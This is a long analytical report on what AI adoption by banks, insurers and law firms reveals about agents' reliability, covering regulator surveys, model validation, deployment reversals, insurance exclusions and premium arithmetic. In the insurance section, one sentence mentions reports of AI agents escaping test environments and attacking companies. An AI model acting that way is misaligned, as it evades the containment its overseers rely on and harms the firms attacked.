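The 2% figure for full autonomy in 2024 is a share of AI uses, while the 2% figure for 2026 is a share of firms, so the two surveys can't show whether autonomy grew. Suppose 100 firms have 20 uses of AI each, and 40 of the 2,000 uses are fully autonomous. Those 40 uses could belong to as few as two firms or as many as 40, so 2% of uses could mean anywhere from 2% to 40% of firms.

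The technology also changed between the surveys. In 2024 the most common type was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees to score, for example, the risk that a card payment is fraudulent. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's agents, made up 17% of uses. By 2026 generative AI accounted for 56% of systems. Some of the fully autonomous uses in 2024 were probably fraud filters, which have to accept or decline a payment faster than a person could review it. Banks' long-standing trust in such filters isn't evidence about agents.

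Both surveys asked firms to rate the materiality of their AI systems, meaning how much a system matters to the firm's decisions, customers and finances. Firms rated about 7% of systems as highly material in 2026, down from 16% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). The number of highly material systems still rose, so the total number of systems must have more than doubled (16/7 is about 2.3), partly because more firms responded. Most of the growth was therefore in uses that firms consider less important, where even a mediocre tool can be worth having.

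The ten firms with the most systems reported 43% of the total, while almost half of firms had ten or fewer systems. One large bank could therefore lower the sector's share of highly material systems by adding several hundred minor tools, even if no other firm changed anything.

### Why the surveys disagree

Other surveys give quite different shares of firms with agents. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found agents in "active adoption" at 52% of financial firms. CIO Dive reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, put the share of firms that have deployed agents at 62% in June 2026. Reuters reported that 51% of banks are piloting them.

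| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, October 2026 | 105 UK financial firms | Any deployed agent | 80% |
| Cloud Security Alliance, June 2026 | Financial services firms | Deployed agents | 62% |
| Cambridge, April 2026 | 352 fintechs and traditional institutions worldwide | Pilots (29%) and more advanced use (23%) | 52% |
| Reuters | Banks | Pilots | 51% |

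Pilots explain part of the disagreement. Excluding them lowers the Cambridge figure from 52% to 23%, which widens the gap with the British 80%. The type of firm probably explains much of the rest. The Cambridge sample is global, and 53% of its industry respondents spend less than $100,000 a year on AI, an amount a large British bank could spend in a day. It also includes 203 fintechs, young companies that sell financial services through technology. Of these, 57% were adopting agents, compared with 45% of traditional institutions, so a survey of banks alone would have produced a lower figure. The British survey also came out six months later, and a firm could count towards its 80% by giving its programmers a coding agent.

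The figures on autonomy differ even more, but the two surveys may have found much the same thing and defined the word differently. According to CIO Dive, 93% of the firms with agents in the Cloud Security Alliance's report gave them autonomy. That is 58% of all the firms in the report, compared with 2% in the British survey. But if the Alliance counted any agent that can act within set rules, its 58% falls within the British range of 46% to 70%.

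Even the share of firms that use any AI varies widely depending on which firms are surveyed. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites an official survey from early 2025 in which 21% of finance and real-estate firms had adopted AI, compared with about 75% in the regulators' 2024 survey. The 21% figure includes property businesses and many small firms, and across the economy larger firms adopted AI at more than twice the rate of smaller ones. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence now finance sector’s ‘connective tissue’* reports that the banking software supplier Finastra found that 99% of UK financial firms use AI.

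Together, these surveys give a rough picture in which most large financial firms have some agent but far fewer have one that matters. None of them counts the payments, refunds or account changes that agents complete without review.

### How banks decide whether to trust a model

Banks use a formal procedure called model risk management to decide whether to rely on a model. For example, a model might predict that 3% of a group of borrowers will default. The bank records the model in an inventory, typically with its purpose, owner and known limits. Someone who didn't build the model then validates it by examining its data and assumptions and testing it on loans that weren't used to build it. US regulators call this "effective challenge", and it requires a validator with enough expertise, independence and standing in the bank to get the model changed. Once the model is in use, the bank compares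 the predicted 3% with the actual default rate. If 5% default, the bank may recalibrate the model, restrict its use or replace it.

The current US version is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued in April to replace guidance from 2011. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under the guidance, banks generally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need can start earlier under tighter limits. The guidance is not compulsory, and examiners won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

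A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks must still manage the risks of agents under the general expectations for all their systems, and that the regulators plan to request information about banks' use of such AI. So a US bank may well validate an agent as carefully as a credit model, but an outsider can't assume that it does.

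In November the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework for assessing agents. OCC (2026) suggests classifying an agent by the consequences of failure, the authority it has and the degree of human oversight. A simple agent that can start transactions could therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new requirements for banks. It distinguishes a "human in the loop", who approves an action before it happens, from a "human on the loop", who watches and can intervene. A bank with either could truthfully say its agent has human oversight, but it counts as assisted use only if the human is in the loop.

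A 2023 statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness, applies to British banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. It covers the same topics (inventory, independent validation and monitoring) but doesn't exclude agents. At meetings summarised in Bank of England (2026), several participants from regulated firms called the statement pragmatic. Several also said their traditional approach to validation couldn't continue in its current form as agents spread, because it relies on understanding how a model's inputs produce its outputs.

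An agent that investigates missing payments, for example, might read a customer's message, query two internal systems, write to another bank and close the case. It gives the validator no predicted figure, such as 3%, to compare with a later result. The validator instead has to decide what a good investigation looks like, check the individual steps and test what the agent does when the other bank's reply is ambiguous. They may have to repeat all this whenever the supplier updates the underlying model. Some participants in the Bank's meetings wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do, which seems a sensible response.

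### Is a bank's approval better evidence?

Good validation can make a bank's decision to deploy an agent much more informative about the agent's reliability. In the earlier example, a firm deployed a reliable agent with probability 0.3 and an unreliable one with probability 0.15, so a deployment raised a forecaster's belief that the agent was reliable from 50% to 67%. If an independent validator must also approve each agent, and passes 90% of reliable agents and 30% of unreliable ones, the probabilities fall to 0.27 and 0.045. The likelihood ratio is then 6, and a deployment raises belief to 86%. If the validator mostly accepts the supplier's assurances and passes 80% of unreliable agents, the ratio is only 2.25 and belief rises to 69%, barely more than the 67% without validation.

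The British survey suggests that many approvals are closer to the weaker case. Wraight reports that 77% of firms claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% claimed it for systems from outside suppliers. For suppliers' systems, 81% relied on vendor assurance and contracts, and 54% of firms found it difficult to apply model risk management to suppliers' models. This affects important systems too, since outside suppliers provided 53% of the highly material ones, up from 35% in 2024.

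Policies are also more common than monitoring or reviews. DIGIT reports that 94% of the firms that completed the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews. A bank that doesn't monitor an agent after approving it has no way to learn that the approval was a mistake, so the agent's continued use is little evidence that it is reliable.

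Personal liability should make managers at British firms more careful. The FCA intends to hold bosses responsible for agents' wrongdoing through its senior managers regime, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). The regime makes named executives responsible for areas of a firm's business, and the FCA can pursue those executives after they change jobs. This partly addresses the earlier problem of a manager who approves an agent and leaves before the losses occur.

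The same pressures make a bank's decision not to use an agent weaker evidence about the agent's reliability. Participants in the Bank of England's meetings said that cautious risk departments may delay deployment, partly because they lack AI expertise and partly because they want to be able to prove compliance. US examiners have begun asking about AI during routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that by October regulators were stepping up efforts to contain the risks. A bank might hold back a reliable agent just to avoid difficult questions from an examiner.

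A bank's approval of an agent is probably better evidence of reliability than a typical hospital's or law firm's if the bank built the agent and can quickly count its mistakes, such as payments that bounce or go to the wrong account. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were in a similar position with mortgage underwriting in the 1990s, when they had both the loan records and the losses. If a bank buys an agent from a supplier and can't inspect it, the bank's reputation for careful validation shouldn't count for much.

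### Deployments and reversals

BNY, a US bank that holds and services assets for other institutions, calls some of its agents "digital employees". By mid-2025 it had dozens, with their own logins and human managers. One type validated payment instructions, and another fixed weaknesses in the bank's code. BNY assigned each copy to a single team so that no agent could reach information across the whole company. This limits the damage from a mistake, so the bank could accept a higher error rate than if the agents had wider access. BNY soon reported more than a hundred digital employees, but that number doesn't show how often they made mistakes with payment instructions.

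The Swedish bank Klarna built a customer service assistant with OpenAI that can manage refunds and returns. In its first month, early in 2024, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, or two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said that customers finished their business in under two minutes instead of 11, and that repeat enquiries fell by 25%. Of these figures, the drop in repeat enquiries is the best evidence of reliability, because a customer who gets a wrong answer often has to come back. But it doesn't account for customers who give up or never notice that a refund was too small.

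In 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered as a result. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human. The reversal was partial, since Klarna kept the assistant, which may have been reliable enough for simple questions all along. Outsiders could not have detected the problem from the launch figures, because speed and conversation counts can look excellent while difficult cases go badly.

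Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed course much faster. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and having team leaders answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, said it had been wrong to consider the jobs redundant, and let the workers keep them.

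An outsider could have used the bank's own figure to question the plan. If an average call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls are about 333 hours of work, or roughly nine full-time jobs. The voice bot alone could have justified cutting 45 jobs only if calls averaged around 50 minutes, or somewhat less allowing for breaks and quiet periods. The bank may have expected further savings or had other reasons for the cuts, but the drop in calls it announced didn't support the decision.

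The reversal shows that the bank misjudged how many people it needed. It isn't evidence of how often the voice bot gave wrong answers, because the bot might have handled simple calls perfectly while the number of difficult ones rose. The bank remained interested in AI and, according to CIO Dive, appointed its first chief AI officer in early 2026 to expand its use by customers and employees.

Still, a reversal can reveal things that an announcement doesn't, because a bank usually announces an agent when it has only a pilot and a forecast of savings, but reverses the decision after seeing the agent deal with ordinary customers. A bank also has more reason to publicise a launch than a mistake, so its admission that an agent failed is more credible than its promise that one will succeed. In the Australian case, the reversal also brought out evidence from the people answering the phones, which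 the bank had left out of its announcement.

Public reversals are rare, so the absence of one is only weak evidence that an agent is reliable. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of publicly scaling back an unreliable agent within a year, and a 5% chance of publicly scaling back a reliable one. A forecaster who starts out 50% confident that the agent is reliable would drop to 20% after a reversal, but rise only to 54% after a year without one. Commonwealth Bank's mistake became public because it had announced job cuts and a union challenged them. A bank that had cut no jobs could have sent the calls back to its staff without telling anyone.

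## What do insurers' use of agents and their cover for AI losses show?

Unlike a bank, an insurer has to judge other firms' agents as well as its own, because it decides whether its policies will pay for the harm those agents cause. In 2026 many insurers were expanding their own use of AI while asking regulators to let them exclude it from the policies they sell. The two decisions are compatible because they depend on different information and different losses.

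### How insurers use AI

Official US surveys of insurers mostly predate agents. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which state regulators coordinate, has surveyed one type of insurer at a time. In 2023, 88% of car insurers used or planned to use AI or machine learning, as Hilton reported in *NAIC survey* (2023). A later NAIC survey of 93 health insurers in 16 states found that 84% used AI or machine learning. The two figures aren't comparable, because they cover different types of insurer and the first includes plans. Both also count any machine learning, such as a model that sets car premiums. In March 2026, twelve states began testing a more detailed tool for examining insurers' AI, according to Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States*.

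For its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), Europe's insurance authority, EIOPA, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries, which collect about 80% of EU premiums. About 65% were using generative AI, but most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. *Generative AI EU Market Survey* (Mitton and Smith, 2026) reports that 64% of uses were internal, that insurers kept a "human in the loop" and that they had little appetite for agents, especially in dealings with customers. Lehtmets adds that 75% of customer-facing uses were still proofs of concept. If the other 36% of uses were all customer-facing, only about 9% of all uses were customer-facing and past the proof-of-concept stage.

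North American insurers may be further along. The consultancy Datos Insights surveyed property and casualty insurers there in early 2026 and concluded that agents had reached early production. But many of these insurers may be adopting agents because others have. When the rating agency AM Best asked 152 insurers and agencies about their approach to AI, only 20% called themselves first movers. Risk & Insurance's *Most Insurers Expect AI to Transform Their Business* reports that 53% were cautiously keeping pace with the industry and 27% aimed to learn from other companies. If those answers were accurate, four in five were watching what other insurers did, so a forecaster shouldn't treat each new adopter as a separate judgement.

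Claims suit early use of agents because many are small and similar. In 2025 Allianz introduced a group of agents in Australia for claims of up to A$500 for food spoiled in a power cut. The agents check the policy, confirm there was a storm and look for signs of fraud. An employee then decides whether to pay. This could be worthwhile even with mediocre agents, because a person makes the decision and a wrong payment costs Allianz at most A$500.

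### Who pays for a wrong denial?

An insurer loses money when its AI agent wrongly approves a claim, but the customer loses money when the agent wrongly refuses one, unless they appeal and win.

In 2023, patients and doctors appealed only about 12% of the prior authorization requests that private Medicare insurers denied, according to the health policy organisation KFF, and won more than 80% of those appeals at least in part. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for 100 nursing-home stays that cost $10,000 each. If 12 patients appeal and all win, the insurer pays $120,000 and keeps $880,000. If it had wrongly approved 100 such stays instead, it would have lost the full $1 million.

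The threshold model sets no maximum acceptable error rate for wrong denials, because the insurer gains from them. Letting software deny claims without review is therefore almost no evidence that the software is accurate. Letting it approve claims without review is better evidence, although reviewing small claims may cost more than the mistakes it would prevent. Fines, lawsuits and lost customers reduce the insurer's gain from wrong denials, and the insurer may also have to pay for another hospital stay if a patient goes home too early.

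The best-known dispute over such denials concerns nH Predict, a program that a UnitedHealth subsidiary used to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. It compares each patient with similar past patients, so it is a prediction tool and not an agent. In a class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023, patients' families allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates to cut off payment for nursing-home care, overriding the patients' doctors. UnitedHealth denies this and says that its medical directors, not nH Predict, make coverage decisions under Medicare's rules.

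In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the families to argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract with patients. The judge did not rule on how accurate nH Predict was.

The families also allege that nH Predict has an error rate of 90%, because patients who appeal win about nine times in ten. By their account, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, which wouldn't show whether the other 9,980 denials were correct. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. It could also be high, since some patients are too ill to appeal.

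A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024, using UnitedHealth's own records, that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The rise is consistent with the families' account, but it doesn't show how many denials were wrong or whether nH Predict caused them.

Medicare itself is testing AI in prior authorization. Its WISeR pilot began in six states in January 2026 and is due to last six years. Private contractors use AI to help review requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators. Medicare pays the contractors a share of the spending they avert, so a contractor can make money from a wrong denial if nobody reverses it. Medicare tries to offset this incentive by requiring a qualified clinician to make every denial and by linking payment to the quality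 of the reviews.

Where the law requires human review of denials, an insurer's use of it reveals little about the software. Since 2025, for example, California has required that a licensed clinician make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. The WISeR pilot could still provide useful evidence if Medicare published how often reviewers rejected the software's recommendations, and how often denials were overturned when a random sample was appealed on patients' behalf.

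### How an insurer prices AI risk

An insurer that covers another firm's agent bears the cost of the agent's mistakes, so its price should contain information about reliability. The premium has to cover the expected loss, a margin in case that estimate is too low, and the insurer's expenses and profit. If expenses and profit take a share *x* of the premium, then

premium = (expected loss + margin for uncertainty) / (1 − *x*)

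Suppose a group of clinics has an agent that answers 50,000 patient messages a year. The insurer estimates that one message in 100,000 will lead to a claim and that the average claim will cost $100,000. It therefore expects half a claim, or $50,000 in losses, each year.

The margin an insurer adds for uncertainty depends on its data. If it has records of only 50,000 messages, none of which led to a claim, the rule of three gives an upper bound of six claims per 100,000 messages. At that rate, the clinics would have three claims a year, costing $300,000. An insurer that wanted to cover that possibility would add a margin of $250,000. With *x* at 25%, the premium would be $400,000.

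If the insurer instead had records of 5 million messages and 50 claims, its estimate would be the same, but the upper bound would be only about 1.3 claims per 100,000 messages. The insurer would need a margin of about $13,000 and would charge a premium of about $84,000. The agent is equally reliable in both cases, yet the insurer with less data charges nearly five times as much. Real insurers use more refined methods, but their prices depend on data similarly.

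One group of clinics would need 100 years to handle 5 million messages, so the insurer has to combine records from many firms. It needs to know how many tasks the agents did, how many led to claims and what those claims cost. It also needs to know which model each firm used and how carefully people checked the output, because the claim rate at firms with good reviewers would be far lower than the rate for an agent working alone.

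### What the loss records contain

The records so far contain little of this. Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*, describes a September 2026 study by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a US research organisation, which examined 713 public incidents and 249 lawsuits involving generative AI. Of the incidents, 599 (84%) involved deepfakes or misinformation. Plaintiffs in 150 of the lawsuits (60%) accused developers of violating intellectual property or training their models improperly.

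According to *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026), firms that merely use AI "barely register in the data yet". This doesn't show that a hospital's or bank's agent is safe. A newspaper will report a fake video of a politician but probably never hear about a bank's agent that paid the same invoice twice. Incident counts also leave out how many tasks agents have done. Ten bad incidents in a billion unreviewed tasks would be reassuring, but ten in a thousand would be alarming.

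Many failures may also never reach a court. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared a database of AI incidents with US federal court opinions. The category for system failures and limitations contained 261 of the incidents (26%) but had no clear counterpart in the opinions. Firms may settle such disputes privately, or the losses may be too small to sue over. Opinions also appear long after the events, so they would be slow to reveal a problem with recent agents.

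The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, working with MIT and Testudo, found more than 700 generative AI suits in the US between 2020 and 2025. According to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026), patent and copyright claims made up 23% of them, far below RAND's 60%. Gallagher Re concludes that firms using other companies' AI bear most of the risk. This is compatible with RAND's findings, because a firm can be exposed to losses that haven't happened yet. But Testudo sells insurance to those firms, so it benefits if they feel exposed.

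Insurers' claims records are also a poor measure of AI losses. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second biggest risk in Allianz's annual survey, but that AI isn't among the top 20 causes of insurance claims. Allianz thinks many AI losses are recorded under other labels, such as cyber or product liability, and that the confirmed ones are "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg". For example, if a clinic's agent gives harmful advice, the insurer may record the claim as ordinary malpractice.

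John Doyle, chief executive of the large insurance broker Marsh, also spoke in October 2026 of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle was arguing against broad exclusions, while Allianz has reason to emphasise hidden risks. Since their interests differ, their agreement that confirmed losses are low is fairly credible. Lawyers' liability insurance may be an early exception, as underwriters there report AI-related losses (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*).

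### The exclusions

Few AI losses are known, but many US insurers have prepared to stop covering them. Most American insurers build their policies from standard forms written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which belongs to the data company Verisk. Three optional ISO forms that let insurers exclude generative AI took effect in January 2026. The table is based on Verisk's descriptions of the forms, as given by Carrier Management, and the examples are invented.

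| Form | Type of cover | Harm it excludes if generative AI is involved | Example of a claim the insurer could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | A restaurant's chatbot tells a customer that a dish contains no nuts, and the customer has an allergic reaction |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury | An AI-written advertisement defames a competitor |
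| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage | A balcony collapses after a builder used AI to calculate its load |

Verisk's new general liability exclusions apply to any system that learns from data and can create "content or responses", according to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. That includes every agent built on a language model, however reliable. For an exclusion to apply, the harm only has to arise out of generative AI. A contractor who used it for a single estimate could lose cover for a later claim on the whole job, according to Rosanes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*.

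These forms matter less to a bank or law firm than their wording suggests. General liability policies mainly cover injuries, damaged property and harms such as defamation, and usually don't cover purely financial losses. If a bank's agent sent money to the wrong account, the bank would claim on its professional liability or crime insurance. An exclusion in those policies would be more relevant to agents in regulated industries.

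The insurer Berkley has written such an exclusion for professional liability, directors' and officers' liability, and fiduciary policies. It applies to almost any use of AI and to what a company says about AI. A company that exaggerated its AI's abilities to investors would lose cover for the resulting lawsuit, even if its AI had never made a mistake. An exclusion that broad can't be based on an estimate of how often agents fail.

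Nobody seems to know how many insurers have adopted the exclusions. RAND had no data on this, and a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms didn't know either. The best available count, from the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, is of state filing records rather than insurers. It found 4,078 records up to 31 July 2026, 2,369 of them already in force. If each form in each state counts separately, an insurer that files three forms in 50 places creates 150 records, so 28 such insurers could account for all 4,078.

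Seven insurers made more than 60% of generative AI exclusion filings in early 2026, according to Insuraviews' analysis, reported in Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*. Many of the filings used ISO's wording or something close to it. Several thousand records may therefore reflect only a handful of independent judgements about AI.

Insurers also don't use every form they file, and may add a form only to the policies of customers they consider risky. Regulators have rarely refused a form. Insuraviews counted about 41% of the filings as approved and fewer than 1% as refused, and most of the rest are presumably undecided. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a report by The Information that regulators approved more than 80% of the requests from Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers.

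RAND sorted insurers into those that exclude AI losses, those that explicitly cover them and those whose policies don't mention AI. The last group was the largest. A hospital whose policy doesn't mention AI may be covered for its agent's mistakes, but might find out only after a dispute. If a policy does exclude AI losses, the hospital's decision to keep using an agent is stronger evidence of the agent's reliability only if the hospital has noticed the exclusion, and outsiders usually can't see the policy.

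### The cover on sale

Some insurers sell explicit cover for AI losses. PYMNTS reports that Munich Re and several start-ups, including Armilla and Corgi, offer policies with limits between $2 million and $50 million. Premiums run from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year.

| Seller | What the cover includes | Conditions or limits |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Underperformance, false output, bias, privacy and intellectual property claims | Open to both developers and users of AI |
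| Testudo | Harm to others from AI output, including financial loss, injury and defamation | For firms that use AI from vendors, but not for the vendors |
| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, misuse of data rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act | For firms that develop their own AI applications |
| Coalition | AI-related security failures and fraudulent payment instructions, including deepfakes | Doesn't generally cover an agent's wrong answers |

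A premium is a rough ceiling on the loss an insurer expects. Suppose a policy with a $2 million limit costs $1,000, and the insurer pays either the full limit or nothing. The insurer loses money if it pays more than once in 2,000 years of cover, so it must think a claim is very unlikely. But that may be because the customer uses AI only to write advertisements, or because the policy excludes most of what could go wrong. Published price ranges don't show which premium goes with which limit or which kind of agent.

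The cover is better evidence of reliability if the insurer has tested the agent. Armilla assesses a system before insuring it. Its cover, launched at Lloyd's of London in 2025, was meant to pay claims when a tool performed worse than it had in that assessment. A chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% might qualify, while one that stayed at 95% and made an occasional costly mistake might not. An insurer selling such a policy is betting that the agent will stay as good as it was in the test, which could be true even if a 5% error rate is unsafe.

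Testudo, by contrast, promised customers no invasive audits, which makes its policy easier to buy but less informative about any particular agent. Testing is not yet routine elsewhere either. An insurance educator quoted in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* couldn't confirm that even a firm's general AI governance was a standard or decisive factor in whether insurers accept the firm. A policy like the malpractice cover that Utah requires of Doctronic would be more informative if the insurer published what it had checked.

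### Are agents unreliable, or just hard to price?

Insurers may have added the exclusions because they cannot estimate the losses, or because they fear that one fault will hit many customers at once. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* reports that insurers cite the opacity of AI systems, the difficulty of modelling losses and the potential for systemic harm. These reasons point to those concerns more than to a belief that AI agents make too many mistakes.

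Insurers' fear of simultaneous losses can make cover expensive even when agents are reliable. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, so it expects to pay $10 million. If the losses are independent, it will rarely pay more than $20 million, so it needs about $10 million of spare capital. If that capital costs 5% a year, it adds $500 to each firm's premium, on top of the $10,000 expected loss.

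Now suppose that all 1,000 firms use the same model, and that there is a 1% chance that a bad update causes the loss at every firm at once. The expected payment is still $10 million, but if the update fails, the insurer owes $1 billion. It therefore needs $990 million of spare capital, which adds $49,500 to each premium. Cover now costs each firm almost six times as much, even though its agent is as reliable as before.

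A report by the broker WTW warns that one AI failure could cause losses for thousands of policyholders and across several kinds of insurance, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers*. RAND adds that a court ruling could do the same by suddenly making a common practice unlawful. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, warned in the prospectus for its stock market listing that a catastrophic AI incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity, as Sellers reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026).

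The timing of the exclusions also suggests that insurers were not reacting to a record of failures. They began filing the ISO forms in August 2025, and monthly filings peaked in February 2026. Confirmed losses were still low that November. Reports of agents escaping test environments and attacking companies mostly came after the February peak. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reports that cyber insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley have since been reviewing their wording. This is a more direct response to agents' behaviour, although those incidents caused no reported damage.

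Insurers apparently treated generative AI much like other hazards when choosing which policies to exclude it from. About 40% of the generative AI exclusions that Insuraviews studied were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay only after a customer's main policy has run out. These policies also accounted for about 40% of exclusion filings of all kinds in Insuraviews' breakdown, including those for chemicals and war. The AI figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that insurers fear very large losses from AI.

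Insurers' own use of AI also fits the pricing explanation. An insurer could sensibly trust its own agent and decline to insure an identical one elsewhere. It can read its own agent's error logs, keep an employee in charge of payments and cap what the agent may spend, but it can't do any of this for thousands of customers. This may explain the tension PYMNTS sees in insurers using agents for claims and underwriting while refusing to cover other companies' AI.

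Still, insurers are uncertain about losses partly because they are uncertain about reliability. If they had strong evidence that agents almost never caused harm, they could estimate expected losses more easily, and fewer of them would want an exclusion. European insurers in the EIOPA survey named false or invented output as the main risk of generative AI. Suppose an insurer has an 80% chance of filing an exclusion if agents are unreliable and a 60% chance if they are reliable. A forecaster who starts at 50% should lower their belief that agents are reliable to 43% after one filing, and hardly any further when other insurers file the same form.

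### What happened with cyber insurance

Insurers faced a similar situation with cyberattacks, which older property and liability policies often didn't mention. The industry called this "silent cyber". In 2017 the NotPetya malware disabled tens of thousands of computers at the drug company Merck, which claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies. Its insurers cited an exclusion for acts of war, but in 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that it didn't apply.

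In 2019, Lloyd's told its insurers to make clear whether each policy covered cyber losses. Many excluded those losses from ordinary policies and sold separate cyber cover. They wanted to know which risks they were taking and to charge for them; they hadn't decided that business computers had become too unreliable to use.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI cover to develop in the same way and consider worries about its insurability exaggerated or unwarranted. They value the US cyber insurance business at $16.6 billion, which is hard to reconcile with a Munich Re estimate of nearly $15 billion worldwide. On either figure, cyber insurance became a large market even though the risk was awkward to insure.

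The comparison is imperfect because businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO addressed cyber risk in its standard liability policies. Trades Coverage found no separate AI insurance for contractors who lose AI cover, at least among products filed with state regulators. AI may also be harder to separate from other causes of loss. An investigator can often trace how a hacker entered a network, but may struggle to tell whether a doctor's mistake came from an agent's summary or the doctor's own judgement.

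In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) warns that exclusions for AI losses could reduce adoption even among firms with reliable agents if a market for replacement cover is slow to appear. A small clinic might abandon a reliable agent because one uninsured claim could bankrupt it, while a large hospital could afford to keep the same agent.

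Insuraviews expects insurers to start writing two kinds of exclusion, blanket ones and ones with exceptions for AI use that customers disclose and can audit. Those exceptions would be much more informative than the current filings. If an insurer examined both agents that approve routine payments and agents that give medical advice, and restored cover only for the payment agents, a general fear of AI would not easily explain the difference.

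## What do deployments in law show?

Law allows a more direct comparison of adoption with error than insurance or banking does, because researchers have tested the AI research tools that law firms buy, and judges publish decisions about mistakes that reach court. The comparison suggests that many lawyers adopted these tools before the tools were reliable.

### Who uses AI in law, and for what

Nearly seven in ten legal professionals used generative AI for work in autumn 2025, more than double the share a year before, according to LawSites' *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of more than 1,300 people by the company 8am, which sells software to law firms. Most firms had no formal AI policy or training, so much of this use probably reflects individual lawyers' choices and isn't evidence that their firms consider the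 tools reliable.

Law firms mostly use AI for work that a lawyer can read before relying on it. In an industry report that The Daily Record (2026) describes, the most common uses were legal research (80%), document review (74%) and summaries (73%). General-purpose tools were more common in firms (55%) than tools built for legal work (35%).

Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) reports that all 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers that described their technology to Bloomberg Law used legal-specific AI in 2025. Firms could choose which questions to answer, so a firm without such tools could have skipped the ones about technology. North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) cites a survey by another software company, Clio, in which 86% of mid-sized firms had adopted AI.

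Agents are much rarer. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, surveyed more than 1,500 organisations for a 2026 report. Only 15% used agentic AI and nearly a third had no plans to, according to Furman's *Law Firms and Legal Departments Dip Toes Into Agentic AI*. The respondents included tax firms and governments as well as law firms and in-house legal teams, so the share in law alone may differ.

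Low use of agents isn't much evidence that they would fail at legal work. *Premortem* (Engelland, 2026) describes two fictional law firms. The first has an agent check whether a new client's interests conflict with those of existing clients. The written procedure doesn't mention that staff also phone a colleague in accounting who remembers which clients have awkward histories. The agent finds no recorded conflict and sends the new client to the wrong team. At the second firm, nobody's bonus depends on the agent's success but somebody will be blamed for a missed deadline, so the lawyers quietly ignore the agent. These are plausible reasons for a firm to reject an agent that scores well in tests.

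### The 2024 test of commercial research tools

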